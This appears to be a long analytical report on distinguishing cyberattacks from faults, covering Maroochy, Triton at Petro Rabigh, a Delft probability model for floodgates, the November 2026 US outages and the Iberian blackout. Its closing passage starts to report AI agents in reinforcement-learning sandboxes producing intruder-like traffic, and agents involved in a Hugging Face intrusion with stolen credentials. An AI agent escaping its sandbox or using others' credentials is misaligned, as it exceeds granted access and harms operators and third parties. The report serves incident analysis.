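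The first investigation at Maroochy did not examine the commands on the radio network, because nobody was recording them. It also seems to have missed the stolen PDS Compact 500, a device that could impersonate any pumping station. A stock check at Hunter Watertech might have shown that one was missing, which would have been a very good reason to stop blaming the installation.

Gutmanis told the conference that the June investigation at Petro Rabigh covered mechanics and engineering but not cybersecurity. The attack hit the controller, but the best evidence was probably on the computer used to program it. According to the indictment, the attackers had installed a backdoor, a hidden way back in, on this workstation before they tried to load Triton. Responders later found remote desktop sessions from the office network to the workstations. They also found traffic from Mimikatz, a tool for stealing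 Windows passwords, which the company's antivirus software had flagged. Someone could also have asked why the key on the affected controller was in the program position.

Gutmanis said that Schneider recommended in June moving the safety system to a more secure network design. That would be good advice for a new plant, but during an intrusion it could have exposed administrators' passwords to a machine the attackers already controlled.

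### When to reopen a closed fault

A failure that returns after a repair is evidence against the original diagnosis, and the evidence is stronger if the repair usually fixes the diagnosed fault. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of an attack at Maroochy started at 1 to 20, that a full reinstallation cures 80% of installation faults, and that an attacker continues after the reinstallation 95% of the time. Continued trouble would then be 4.75 times as likely under an attack as under a fault (0.95 / 0.2), and the odds of an attack would rise to about 1 to 4. If the reinstallation cured only half of such faults, the odds would rise only to about 1 to 10.

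A fault would still be more likely than an attack in both versions. Engineers would also learn less from a second failed repair than from the first, because a fault that survived one reinstallation is more likely to survive another. Recurrence is very little evidence of an attack if nobody has yet fixed the cause. Cloudflare's network failed repeatedly in November 2025 because its systems were still distributing a bad file.

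Engineers could make it a rule to reopen a closed fault and look for an intruder whenever the failure returns after a repair that should have fixed it. At Maroochy, the rule would have applied as soon as the reinstallation failed. Hunter Watertech did well to start logging the radio traffic in early February, but its investigators did not consider malice until much later. Under the rule, they would have considered it while setting up the log.

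That rule would have applied too late at Petro Rabigh, where the recurrence was the second shutdown. Engineers would have needed a stricter rule at the first shutdown, in June. They should close a case as a fault only after they have found a defect that would cause the symptoms or reproduced the failure on a test bench. If they can do neither, they should record the cause as unknown and check for an intruder before restarting.

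The June laboratory result that the processors worked correctly, for example, was mild evidence of an attack, though it probably sounded reassuring. Malware that vanishes when the power goes off leaves a healthy processor, whereas a real hardware fault often leaves a defect that a laboratory can find. If a laboratory finds a defect in half of all faulty processors, a clean result doubles the odds of an attack.

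Intermittent faults are common, and no plant can afford a full forensic investigation every time a device misbehaves and then passes its tests. It therefore makes sense to apply the stricter rule first to safety systems, where a missed attack could kill people. Petro Rabigh was idle for a week in June anyway, long enough to copy the workstation's disk and save the controller's memory before anyone unplugged it. The plant could also have looked for an intruder without announcing an attack, which would have avoided repeating the public false alarms in Illinois and Florida.

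Gutmanis thinks the plant missed an opportunity in June to identify the attackers and prevent the August outage, and he is probably right. Idaho National Laboratory dates their first access to the engineering workstation to around 29 May, so there should have been traces to find. But by the time Gutmanis arrived, the attackers had spent two more months on the network, running their programs repeatedly and getting careless. A team searching in June would have had less evidence, and only one tripped controller as a reason to keep looking.

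## A probability model for telling attacks from faults at a floodgate

The engineers at Maroochy and Petro Rabigh assumed a fault at first. Experts in the Dutch water sector told Sabarathinam Chockalingam, then a doctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology, that operators there also assume a fault at first. Between 2018 and 2023, Chockalingam and several colleagues published a probability model to help operators tell attacks from faults. It is probably the most developed attempt to turn this judgement into a procedure.

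*Combining Bayesian Networks and Fishbone Diagrams* (Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues, 2019) uses a real floodgate in the Netherlands as its example. The researchers visited the gate but do not identify it. A sensor near the gate measures the water level and sends the reading to an industrial controller. When the water reaches a set limit, the controller alerts an operator, who closes the gate. The operator can also see a painted or mounted scale from the operations centre, so even if an attacker replayed old readings, as Stuxnet did, they would eventually disagree with the visible water level. The operator would then know that the readings were wrong, but not why. Closing the gate when there is no need delays cargo ships, and opening it at the wrong time can cause a flood.

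### The three layers

A Bayesian network is a diagram of boxes joined by arrows. Each box represents something uncertain, such as whether a patient has bronchitis, and the arrows usually run from causes to effects. Each box also has a table of probabilities that depend on the boxes pointing to it. When someone enters a fact, a computer uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities for all the other boxes. In a medical example from the 2019 paper, smoking affects the chances of bronchitis and lung cancer, and both can cause fatigue and shortness of breath. If a doctor enters "fatigue, but no shortness of breath", lung cancer is now more likely than bronchitis.

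The top layer of the floodgate network contains conditions that existed before the failure. In the full model (Chockalingam, 2021), five of these conditions make an attack more likely: easy physical access to the sensor or its cable, easy access through a network, no check that the data are intact, software inside the sensor, and a failure to update the sensor's built-in software. The other three make a fault more likely: poor maintenance, no shielding against electromagnetic interference, and a location exposed to severe weather, passing ships or biological growth.

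The middle layer is a single box for the cause of the wrong readings, either an attack or a fault. The 2019 version also had an "others" category for cases such as an operator putting the sensor in the wrong place. The full model leaves this category out because its formula allows only two causes. As a result, it cannot properly represent an operator's mistake, which may be what happened at Oldsmar.

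The bottom layer has nine tests for the operator to carry out after noticing the problem. An attack is more likely if a second sensor is also wrong, other components behave oddly, or the control network has suspicious traffic. A fault is more likely if the cable has deteriorated, the sensor has no power, there is interference along the cable, or cleaning or recalibrating the sensor corrects its readings. The ninth test is whether the readings changed suddenly.

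The top layer serves as a base rate, adjusted for the condition of this sensor, and the tests provide the likelihood ratios.

### Getting the model out of the experts

The Delft researchers had no attack data to learn from, so they needed experts to supply both the variables and the probabilities for their Bayesian network. They worried that people who run floodgates would find such a network hard to read and slow to redraw during a meeting, so they proposed starting with a fishbone diagram, which puts the problem at the head of a fish and its possible causes along the ribs.

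Chockalingam and colleagues used a fishbone diagram, with the factors behind attacks and faults on separate ribs and the tests on added ribs on the other side of the problem. Safety and security specialists could work on the same diagram and see where their suggestions overlapped. For example, outdated technology can contribute to both attacks and faults, and the two groups might otherwise have entered it twice under different names. The researchers would then convert the finished diagram into a network.

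For the full model, the researchers put open questions to five people in a workshop and received nine usable questionnaires. They merged answers that meant the same thing and removed those that described a type of attack rather than a condition that makes one easier. This left 14 factors, which would have required probabilities for 16,384 combinations. They then grouped related factors, which reduced the number to eight and the combinations to 256. Five experts from the Dutch water sector reviewed the structure and suggested no changes.

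Nobody could give 256 sensible probabilities, so the researchers used a formula known as the DeMorgan model, which assumes that each factor acts independently. It needs only nine numbers, one for each factor and one for attacks that none of the listed factors explains:

P(attack) = [1 − (1 − v₀)(1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…] × (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

Here v₀ is the probability that an attack caused the wrong readings when none of the listed factors is present. Only factors that are present enter the formula. Each attack factor contributes a v, which raises the probability, and each fault factor contributes a d, which lowers it.

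Ten experts supplied the probabilities, five in another workshop and five by questionnaire. They could choose from a scale that paired probabilities with words, or give a more precise figure. The researchers averaged the answers, giving each expert equal weight and ignoring missing responses. Collecting 41 probabilities in the workshop took 30 to 45 minutes.

### A worked example

Chockalingam's doctoral thesis, *Distinguishing Attacks and Failures in Industrial Control Systems* (2020), works through a smaller version with two attack factors, two fault factors and three tests. The numbers are only illustrative. The starting value v₀ is 0.15. For the attack factors, v is 0.50 for weak control of physical access and 0.25 for a lack of data checks. For the fault factors, d is 0.85 for a lack of maintenance and 0.50 for a badly written maintenance procedure.

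Suppose the operator finds that the sensor has been well maintained, under a good procedure, but that access to it is weak and nobody checks its data. There is also trouble at other locations, and recalibrating the sensor has not helped. The formula and the thesis's final result give these steps:

| What the operator knows | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| The readings are wrong, but none of the four factors is present | 15% |
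| Physical access control is weak | 57.5% |
| Nobody checks the sensor's data | 68.1% |
| There is trouble elsewhere, and recalibration has not helped | 97.3% |

The two test results raised the odds of an attack from about 2:1 to about 36:1, so together they were about 17 times more likely under an attack than under a fault.

If the sensor had also lacked maintenance, the probability of an attack before the tests would have been 10% instead of 68%, and the same test results would have raised it only to about 66%. An operator who didn't check the maintenance records could therefore be far too confident that the cause was an attack.

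### Do the experts' numbers make sense?

The full model can produce a very high probability of an attack before anyone has done a test. Chockalingam gives 97% when all five attack factors are present and no fault factor is. The probability falls to 24% if the sensor's location is exposed, to 9% if the sensor also lacks shielding, and to 2% if it is also poorly maintained. Together, these three facts about the sensor reduce the odds of an attack by a factor of more than a thousand.

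The 97% looks much too high. Experts in the same sector told the researchers that there had been few or no cyberattacks on their infrastructure, while sensors fail regularly. As at Oldsmar, weak security shows only that an attack was possible. The researchers did tell the experts to assume a "substantial" threat level, and a sheltered, well-maintained sensor is less likely to fail. But such sensors still fail sometimes, and those failures are surely more common than successful attacks on floodgates.

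The wording of the questions may have distorted the numbers in the other direction. To obtain d for a fault factor, the researchers asked how probable a fault would be if that were the only factor present. In the formula, however, d is the proportion by which the factor reduces the probability of an attack. In the thesis example, a fault already has a probability of 85% when no factor is present. An expert who thought that a bad maintenance procedure raised this to 90% would answer 0.90. The formula would then cut the probability of an attack from 15% to 1.5%, although the expert meant 10%. If the ten experts answered the question as written, the full model underestimates the probability of an attack on a sensor that is also in poor condition.

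The network treats the test results as independent once the cause is known, but one software bug could affect both the second sensor and other components. The model would then count that one bug as two separate signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's bad update is an extreme example of a single fault with many symptoms.

### How the researchers evaluated it

The researchers could not experiment on a working floodgate, and the Netherlands had no test installation that resembled one, so they evaluated the model themselves on two invented scenarios. The model favoured a fault in the first scenario, where the sensor was hard to reach, badly maintained and exposed to biological growth, its cable had deteriorated, and the sensor worked again after cleaning. It favoured an attack in the second, where the sensor was easy to reach, well maintained and sheltered from biological growth, and another sensor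 was also wrong.

These results show that the model behaves as its designers intended, but most engineers would have reached the same conclusions without it. A harder test would use mixed evidence, such as suspicious network traffic around a neglected sensor that starts working again after cleaning. Chockalingam acknowledges that further evaluation is needed to establish how much an operator should trust the results.

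The authors defend their use of expert estimates on practical grounds. Water authorities keep reports of technical failures but will not release them, and the little attack data that exists is also confidential. Researchers in other fields have built similar networks from small groups of experts, including two cancer specialists for one model and eight people with maritime experience for another. The floodgate experts also gave fairly similar answers on most of the five variables for which the 2021 paper shows the spread. This suggests that they understood the questions in the same way, but it is weak evidence that their answers are right, because people who have rarely or never seen an attack can easily share the same wrong idea of one.

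The paper suggests that other sectors could start from the same model structure but would need to ask their own experts for the probabilities. It also proposes learning from exercises in which one team attacks a test plant and another defends it.

*A Prototype Tool for Distinguishing Attacks and Technical Failures* (Abbas, Chockalingam and colleagues, 2021) presents software for the approach, on the grounds that existing programs for Bayesian networks are unsuitable for industrial control systems. The tool can update the starting probabilities automatically from past incidents, expert knowledge or both. This could gradually correct a figure like the 97% if the operator diagnosed the past incidents correctly, but attacks recorded as faults would make the next attack harder to recognise. The tool still needed further evaluation. *Probability elicitation for Bayesian networks* (Chockalingam,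 Pieters and colleagues, 2023), a journal article on obtaining the probabilities from experts, again demonstrates the method on an example.

### An attacker who knows the tests

The thesis's summary lists three limitations, which are the lack of historical data, the small number of experts and the absence of a trial on a real system. It does not mention the possibility that an attacker fakes the test results, which could be just as serious.

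Suppose recalibration restores correct readings in 60% of faults and 5% of attacks. Restored readings would then be twelve times as likely under a fault as under an attack. But an attacker who is forging the readings could stop for a few days after seeing a technician recalibrate the sensor. If half of attackers did this, correct readings would follow recalibration in about 52% of attacks, and the test would barely help to tell attacks from faults.

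Experts could partly account for this in the network by giving a higher probability that an attack will pass each test an attacker can fake, which would make the model rely less on those tests. They would have to guess how many attackers are careful enough to fake them. Operators could also give more weight to checks that are hard to fake remotely, such as inspecting the cable or connecting a separate instrument at the sensor.

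Some attacks may be impossible to identify with much confidence, whatever the operator does. Fahim (2025) developed a way to calculate the highest confidence with which a monitor could identify behaviour caused by a sensor attack in a given control system. The method represents the system as a series of discrete events with known probabilities. A similar calculation for the floodgate would be useful before anyone relied on the nine tests, because it could show where the operator needs another source of evidence.

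### What practitioners have, and what classifiers can add

Few practitioners seem to have a method like this. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, interviewed 19 people, including security experts, researchers at test plants, and engineers from steel and water plants. Eighteen had adopted no measure for separating attacks from faults, or knew of no algorithm that came close to doing this reliably. The sample is too small and mixed to represent the industry, and an engineer with good informal habits might still have reported having no method. But the result fits what happened at Maroochy and Petro Rabigh.

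The engineers interviewed also said that they usually treat an anomaly as a maintenance problem and keep the process running. If they believed it was an attack, they might shut the plant down for hours. An alarm that does not distinguish attacks from faults could therefore stop production because of a worn sensor.

Many researchers train machine-learning programs to detect anomalies in a plant's data. Ahmed and colleagues report that most of these programs cannot distinguish attacks from faults because they detect only departures from normal behaviour. In a water distribution test plant, a statistical detector could not distinguish the pressure readings of a deliberate leak from those of a fault that resembled one.

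A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as attacks or faults. Chockalingam mentions one for electricity grids but objects that water operators lack the data to train their own. Researchers can produce some of this data in a test plant by breaking equipment on purpose and staging attacks. They can imitate known faults reasonably well, but they cannot stage attacks that nobody has thought of.

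A classifier trained on a test plant may also learn an unrealistic base rate. Suppose it labels 95% of attacks and 5% of faults as attacks. If the test data contain equal numbers of each, 95% of its attack reports will be correct. At a real plant with 20 faults for every attack, about 49% will be correct, even if it recognises each kind of event as well as it did in the test data.

The Delft model needs no training data, and it can use facts missing from sensor readings, such as whether anyone has cleaned the sensor. A classifier can continuously examine far more readings than an operator can. Ahmed's group recommends combining data from the physical process with data from the network, because a forged reading may leave traces in network traffic even when the process looks exactly as it would after a fault. A plant could add a classifier's output to the Delft model as a tenth test, after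 measuring how often the classifier mislabels faults on the plant's equipment.

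## The American outages of November 2026 and the Iberian blackout of 2025

Chockalingam's team built its model for an operator who has time to run nine tests, but American officials had only a few hours on the afternoon of 13 November 2026. Radar and radio links were failing at air traffic control centres across the country, a day after a large Microsoft outage, and officials feared that another country was attacking. By the next day they had decided that the cause was a fault, and the evidence published since then supports them. Investigators in Spain and Portugal spent months on the same question after the blackout of 28 April 2025.

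### Seven outages in six days

ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) lists six of the November outages with the explanations the systems' owners gave. The Microsoft outage came first.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | What the owner said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email, collaboration and AI services | It had no indication of a link with the ground stop |
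| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Radar and communications links | Work to replace copper wire with fibre flooded the network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Online transactions, with delays at other banks | A "software bug" |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Several applications that pilots use | A "technology issue" unrelated to cybersecurity |
| 17 November | Apple | Apple Pay, the App Store and iCloud, for some users | An internal update |
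| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-in on its website and app | A technical issue, with no indication of a cybersecurity cause |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network, which slowed down | Degradation during scheduled routine maintenance |

The explanations from Apple and the NSA are much more informative than "technology issue", which could describe almost any failure, including one that an attacker caused. Apple and the NSA each named something their own staff were doing at the time, which an investigator could check against a change record. However, the NSA would have good reasons to hide a successful attack on a classified network, so its statement is weak evidence by itself.

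People were already nervous. In *FAA telecom problems that triggered the ground stop were so alarming*, Ma (2026) mentions hackers who had spoiled food by warming freezers across Europe and at American military bases, and an October with so many attacks that it became known as "Black October". Iran, which was at war with the United States, had threatened to retaliate online. It was therefore reasonable to start with higher odds of an attack than in a quiet month.

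### The flood in the air traffic network

The FAA's 22 en route centres, which direct planes at high altitude, rely on a network that the contractor L3Harris owns and operates. L3Harris has been moving this network from copper lines to optical fibre, and on 13 November a technician was installing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas.

Soon after the router came on, it began sending out a flood of connection attempts, which the FAA put at 1,000 every four to five seconds (Scribner, 2026, *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*). *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (MPR News, 2026) reports that controllers at 17 of the 22 centres saw radar and communications signals come and go, at times on both their primary and backup lines.

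At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, the FAA noticed the instability, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a nationwide ground stop, which keeps departing planes on the ground. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., according to the FAA's account in Hanson (2026), *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days.

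The symptoms closely resembled a denial-of-service attack, which Cloudflare's engineers wrongly suspected in 2025. The failure of both primary and backup lines could also suggest an attacker who knew which systems to hit. But the flood was only a thousand attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second, which a large website could easily handle. It did so much damage because parts of the FAA's network use technology from the 1980s. The low rate doesn't help much in telling a fault from an attack, since an attacker who knew about the old equipment would not have needed a bigger flood.

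A second router, at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, made an attack look more likely. L3Harris had upgraded that site weeks earlier without any reported trouble, but the router there began flooding the network at the same time as the one in Arkansas. Two devices hundreds of miles apart are very unlikely to develop unrelated faults in the same hour, so the failures must have been connected. An attacker sending commands to both routers would explain the timing.

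The network itself could also have connected them. Antonio Neri is the chief executive of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the router's maker, Juniper. He told Burke (2026), in *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*, that the device had an unnecessary feature switched on called multicasting, which sends one message to many receivers. If the Texas router had the same setting, messages from Arkansas could have prompted it to send out its own, and each router could have kept the other sending. This is a guess, but it fits Duffy's later description of a "loop of data" and the FAA's next step, which was to switch off broadcasting on about 60 similar routers.

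### Ruling out an attack in one evening

Officials used two kinds of evidence on the first day. The first came from the intelligence agencies. The White House activated its Situation Room, and the director of national intelligence, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA joined a call. Duffy said that they saw no chatter and none of the "footprints" that usually come with a cyberattack (Ma, 2026, *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have*).

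This was reassuring but fairly weak evidence. Some attackers boast or discuss their plans where intelligence agencies can hear them, but a careful state would try not to. Stuxnet ran for years before anyone outside the operation described it publicly.

The second kind of evidence came from the network. Engineers traced the flood to El Dorado and Amarillo, and the system stabilized after L3Harris blocked traffic from both sites. This showed where the flood came from but not whether it was deliberate, because blocking the source of an attack would have had the same effect. It was more useful to know that a technician had just been installing a router at one of the two sites.

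Suppose technicians are switching on a new router somewhere in the network during 1% of working hours. An outside attacker who knew nothing about the work would start a flood during an installation about 1% of the time, and from the same site even less often. A botched installation would almost always produce that timing. The coincidence would therefore be at least 100 times more likely with a fault than with such an attack.

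However, an attack that depended on the installation would produce the same timing. The technician might have sabotaged the network, or somebody might have tampered with the router before it arrived. When ABC asked whether sabotage was ruled out, Duffy replied that investigators were looking at a "full suite of issues". He also called the technician a "good American patriot" and said he was believed to be a veteran. This is poor evidence against sabotage, since trusted insiders do sometimes commit it, as Vitek Boden's case in Queensland showed.

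Better evidence about the technician came on 1 December, when the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, testified to a House committee. Technicians had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. On 13 November the router again had trouble configuring, because of a fibre line fault the technician didn't know about, and he "forced it through". A frustrated technician on a second visit is a much more ordinary explanation than a saboteur, who would have had little reason to fail in October.

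Tampering with the router is harder to rule out using public information. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reports that the government said 68 similar devices had caused no problems. That counts against a defect or malicious code common to every unit, but not against tampering with one or two. The two suspect routers went to an L3Harris laboratory in Florida, where FAA staff took part in the examination and the FBI offered help. A good test would be to load the same settings onto an untouched router and connect it to the same mixture of old and new equipment. If that router also flooded the network, investigators would no longer need tampering to explain the failure.

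### From "communication issues" to "bad installation"

The FAA first referred to "communication issues" and said its technicians were investigating. The same day, the White House saw no indication of a "nefarious act", according to the headline of CBS News' *FAA issues nationwide ground stop due to "extraordinary circumstances"*. *Live updates* (Stoddard, 2026) quotes the FAA's phrase "temporary telecommunications outage". That night Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told reporters that the outage didn't appear to be a cyberattack but that "there's nothing certain right now".

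By Saturday the officials were more confident. Bedford announced that "we've all concluded that it's not a cyber issue", and Duffy said that it wasn't a foreign actor. On Sunday Duffy was more careful, saying there was no indication of a hack but promising to tell the public if the FBI found one. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, a set of questions and answers, called the event "a technical problem", and Hanson notes that the document still described the root cause as under investigation.

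Duffy also used "root cause" in two senses that weekend. On Saturday he was comfortable that officials had found it, meaning the place where the flood began. On Sunday he said "we don't actually have the root cause", meaning the reason the router behaved as it did. Both statements were fair, but someone who heard only those phrases could easily have thought that the explanation had turned out to be wrong overnight.

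On 16 November, Duffy told CNBC that the new router had flooded old Cisco equipment, according to Burke's *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (2026). The next day, TMZ's *Sean Duffy Says It's Unclear How Router Overloaded ATC System* (2026) reported that he was still not totally ruling out a hack. Careful wording had disappeared as the Oldsmar story spread, but in this case it became the headline, and Duffy's willingness to hear from the FBI made it look as if he actively suspected a hack.

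On 18 November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told House lawmakers that, based on what he knew that day, the whole series of outages was "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack". That wording did not rule out a lone criminal, but Clayton also said that this was not a cyberattack. On 1 December Bedford testified to a specific fault, the "bad installation" of a router. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) calls it the preliminary root cause.

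### What "no evidence of an attack" means

"No evidence of an attack" means that a search found none, so its value depends on how good the search was. "Evidence of no attack" is a finding that would be surprising if there had been an attack. Examples would be an untouched router that floods a test network, or a complete set of records showing that only the technician had changed the settings.

An official could truthfully say "no evidence of an attack" after either a quick search or a thorough one, but a thorough search that finds nothing lowers the odds of an attack much more. Take the odds of 1 to 11.5 from the European telecom figures for 2024. If checks during the first evening would have found one attacker in five, finding nothing would lower the odds only to about 1 to 14. If a laboratory examination two weeks later would have found nine attackers in ten, finding nothing would lower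 the same starting odds to 1 to 115.

Mullin's statement therefore best matched the evidence available on Friday night. Bedford's was stronger than a day's searching alone could justify, but he also knew the timing of the installation, which made an outside attack very unlikely. His statement would have been easier to judge if he had mentioned the search and the timing separately and said what the FBI still had to examine.

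An official who says "no evidence" should ideally say who looked, what they looked at and what they could have missed. Marriott said on the day of the outage that its review "found no indication" of a cybersecurity problem. Customers could not tell whether that review was a thorough search of the login system or a quick look at the alarms.

### The accounts of the FAA, L3Harris and the router's maker

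L3Harris (2026) blamed an "incompatibility" between two types of router, which worsened after the change from copper to fibre and set off a flood of messages. The company asked the router manufacturer, which it did not name, for a software change as a permanent fix.

Bedford emphasized the installation more. He said the bad fibre line kept the router from configuring itself, and when the technician went ahead anyway, the flood spread through a backup copper line. But he also said there was a "design flaw" that neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed until three elements combined.

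A day later Duffy told senators that the technician's company had misconfigured the router. Newsday's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026) quotes him calling it "our vendor's error" and notes that his explanation differed slightly from Bedford's. Duffy also said that L3Harris's technicians in Arkansas were not adequately equipped to monitor for problems.

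HPE said that its device performed exactly as L3Harris had configured it, that the device was not really a router, and that L3Harris had asked a different manufacturer for a software update. That manufacturer seems to have been Cisco, which made the older routers, but Cisco did not comment and L3Harris would not say. In the first week, a source had told Burke and Narcisi (*FAA Stops Installation of HPE Juniper Routers In Wake Of Ground Stop*, 2026) that nobody had determined that the HPE device malfunctioned.

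Most of this can be true at once. A device can follow its settings exactly even when they are wrong for the network. Older routers may then handle the resulting messages badly, and a broken fibre line may divert them onto an untested route. Removing any of these conditions might have prevented the ground stop. The design flaw is the best candidate for the root cause, and the forced installation was the trigger.

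The companies and officials emphasise different faults because they have a lot of money at stake. L3Harris has a contract to upgrade the network that could be worth $3.5 billion. HPE wants to sell networking equipment, and Duffy was asking Congress for $50 billion, nearly double his earlier request. They disagree about which fault mattered most and who should pay for it. Nobody who has examined the equipment has publicly suggested an attack, so their disagreement is not a sign that one is still a serious possibility.

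Some of the evidence remains in doubt. Duffy claimed that L3Harris had failed to provide network test logs after the ground stop, which L3Harris disputes, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). Duffy's department has asked its inspector general to investigate whether the company misrepresented the testing, installation and monitoring. L3Harris is examining its own work, as suppliers did at Maroochy and Petro Rabigh, though this time the FAA is in the laboratory too. L3Harris's statement does not mention Amarillo, so the second router still needs a full public explanation.

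Hanson reports that the inspector general found a similar fault behind a 2009 FAA outage that delayed 820 flights. A technician at Harris, which later became part of L3Harris, had misconfigured a router.

### Would so many failures need one attacker?

On 13 November, Fortune asked in a headline whether there was "a common answer" to the failures of air traffic control, phone systems and email. By four days later, there had been several more failures. Whether seven outages in six days could be a coincidence depends on how often such outages normally happen and on which ones people count.

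Suppose the United States averages two outages a week big enough for national news, and that they happen independently. The chance of seven or more in a given week is then about 0.5%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 21%. People pick out the bad week after it happens, so seven outages in a week are weaker evidence of a common cause than the 0.5% figure would make it seem.

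After the ground stop, smaller outages were also more likely to be added to the list. Apple's outage brought reports from a few thousand of its hundreds of millions of users, and Marriott's affected sign-ins for less than a day. In another week, probably neither would have made a national list of suspicious events. If the usual rate of outages on this scale is four a week, the chance of seven or more in a given week rises to about 11%, so the conclusion depends on the usual rate. The rates used here are made up, and finding the real ones would require counting past outages by a fixed standard.

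Even a cluster of outages too large to be chance would only show that they had something in common, such as a supplier, a piece of software or a deadline. For example, CrowdStrike's update disrupted airlines and hospitals on the same morning without any attacker.

A single attacker should have left some other connection between the victims, such as the same malicious program or the same stolen accounts. Adam Segal, who directs the Council on Foreign Relations' cyber policy program, wrote in the Council's *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing* on 18 November that all the public evidence suggested unconnected events with different causes. None of the victims had blamed hackers. That evidence was thin at that point, and some victims might have kept quiet about an intrusion, but at least seven organisations would have had to do so.

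### Hurried patches and suspicion of AI

Segal reports another possible explanation, in which the outages had a common cause but no attacker. Researchers had recently used AI tools to find major bugs in PHP and Java, which thousands of businesses and governments use. Companies were under great pressure to install patches, and a hurried patch can break the system it is meant to protect. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the outages appeared to result from how quickly AI was changing cybersecurity.

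This is plausible in general. Cloudflare's outage of December 2025 followed a hurried change of this kind. Arun Sundararajan of New York University told ABC News that tools for finding flaws had improved dramatically, but the means of fixing them had not sped up to match (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026).

The article's headline goes beyond what the officials it quotes said. Clayton attributed the outages to "maintenance and technical changes", which includes patching and much else. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the failures had different causes, which hardly supports a single explanation.

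The case for hurried patching is weak when applied to the individual outages:

- **Microsoft:** Its statement that it saw no link with the ground stop has no bearing on patches either way.
- **FAA:** The evidence is against it. L3Harris was replacing copper lines as part of a programme that had already converted thousands of sites, and Bedford called the work "ordinary course-of-business stuff".
- **JPMorgan Chase:** A patch could have introduced the software bug, but the bank's short explanation does not mention one.
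- **United Airlines and Marriott:** Their descriptions are too vague to support any particular cause.
- **Apple:** This is the best fit, because an internal update caused the trouble. Apple did not describe it as a security patch.
- **NSA:** Routine maintenance often includes patches, but "scheduled" and "routine" suggest that nobody was rushing.

There is therefore no direct public evidence that hurried patching was the cause in any of the seven cases, and the ground stop, by far the most serious, almost certainly had another cause. Hurried patching may still explain one or two of the others.

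Some people suspected AI more directly. The FAA had introduced SMART, an AI-supported tool for managing air traffic, a few days before the ground stop. Duffy denied that SMART was connected to the core radar and tracking systems. The recovery also counts against this theory. The network stabilized when L3Harris blocked a radio site and a radar site, which should not have fixed the problem if SMART had been causing it.

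Vasant Dhar, also at New York University, told ABC News on 24 November that "no one has fully explained anything", beyond saying that patches had caused outages. A week earlier, Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees aviation, had made a similar complaint about the ground stop in *Commerce Committee Democrats Demand Clear & Fact-Based Answers From DOT, FAA* (2026). The FAA and L3Harris have since explained a good deal about the ground stop, but Dhar's criticism still applies to United's "technology issue" and JPMorgan's unnamed bug.

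### The inquiries into the Iberian blackout

The electricity grid collapsed across mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 p.m. Spanish time on 28 April 2025. The next day Red Eléctrica, which operates the Spanish grid, said it had found no intrusion into its control systems. A few hours later the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said the government was not yet ruling anything out, and a judge at Spain's National Court opened an inquiry into possible computer sabotage.

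Those positions were compatible. Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, had checked its own systems, but a day's search of those could not rule out an attack on power stations or the companies that control them remotely.

The Spanish government set up a committee with one group of experts on the electrical system and another on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity group examined digital systems at the grid operator and at companies that generate and distribute power. The committee published its report on 17 June, 50 days after the blackout. It found no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the collapse, but it found weaknesses in some companies' security.

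The electrical group's findings were stronger because they explained the blackout without an attacker. Voltage had been unstable that morning, and the grid had too little capacity to control it. When the voltage rose, generators disconnected to prevent damage, or in some cases when they should have stayed connected. Each loss pushed the voltage higher and caused more generators to disconnect, and the grid collapsed within seconds.

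ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, appointed its own panel of experts, including grid operators and regulators from several countries. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in early 2026, most of a year after the blackout. It examined the state of the grid before the collapse, the order in which generators disconnected, the automatic defences and the restoration of power. It also attributed the blackout to a chain of rising voltage and disconnections that had several interacting causes.

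The panel mainly did electrical engineering and did not repeat the forensic search for intruders. Its final report is evidence against an attack because it shows that the recorded voltages and known weaknesses of the grid can account for the collapse. But an attacker who secretly disconnected a few generators could have started a similar chain of events, so the Spanish committee still needed to search the companies' computers.

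Together the two inquiries rule out an attack about as firmly as anyone could expect for a grid with thousands of generators. The American investigation is smaller, covering two routers and one known installation, but by early December it had been running for less than three weeks.

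## AI agents first taken for intruders at Alibaba and Hugging Face

People who suspected AI in the outages of November 2026 had little evidence. In two earlier incidents, security staff saw what looked like an intruder but turned out to be AI agents that nobody had told to attack that target. At the Chinese company Alibaba, the suspicious traffic came from a research team's own servers, and the team had the records to explain it. Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems in July 2026. It learned whose agents were responsible about a week later, when OpenAI contacted it about stolen credentials.

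### Firewall alerts from the training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the incident at Alibaba, where researchers were training ROME, a language model that does programming tasks by running commands and checking the results. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt, or episode, ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting other systems.

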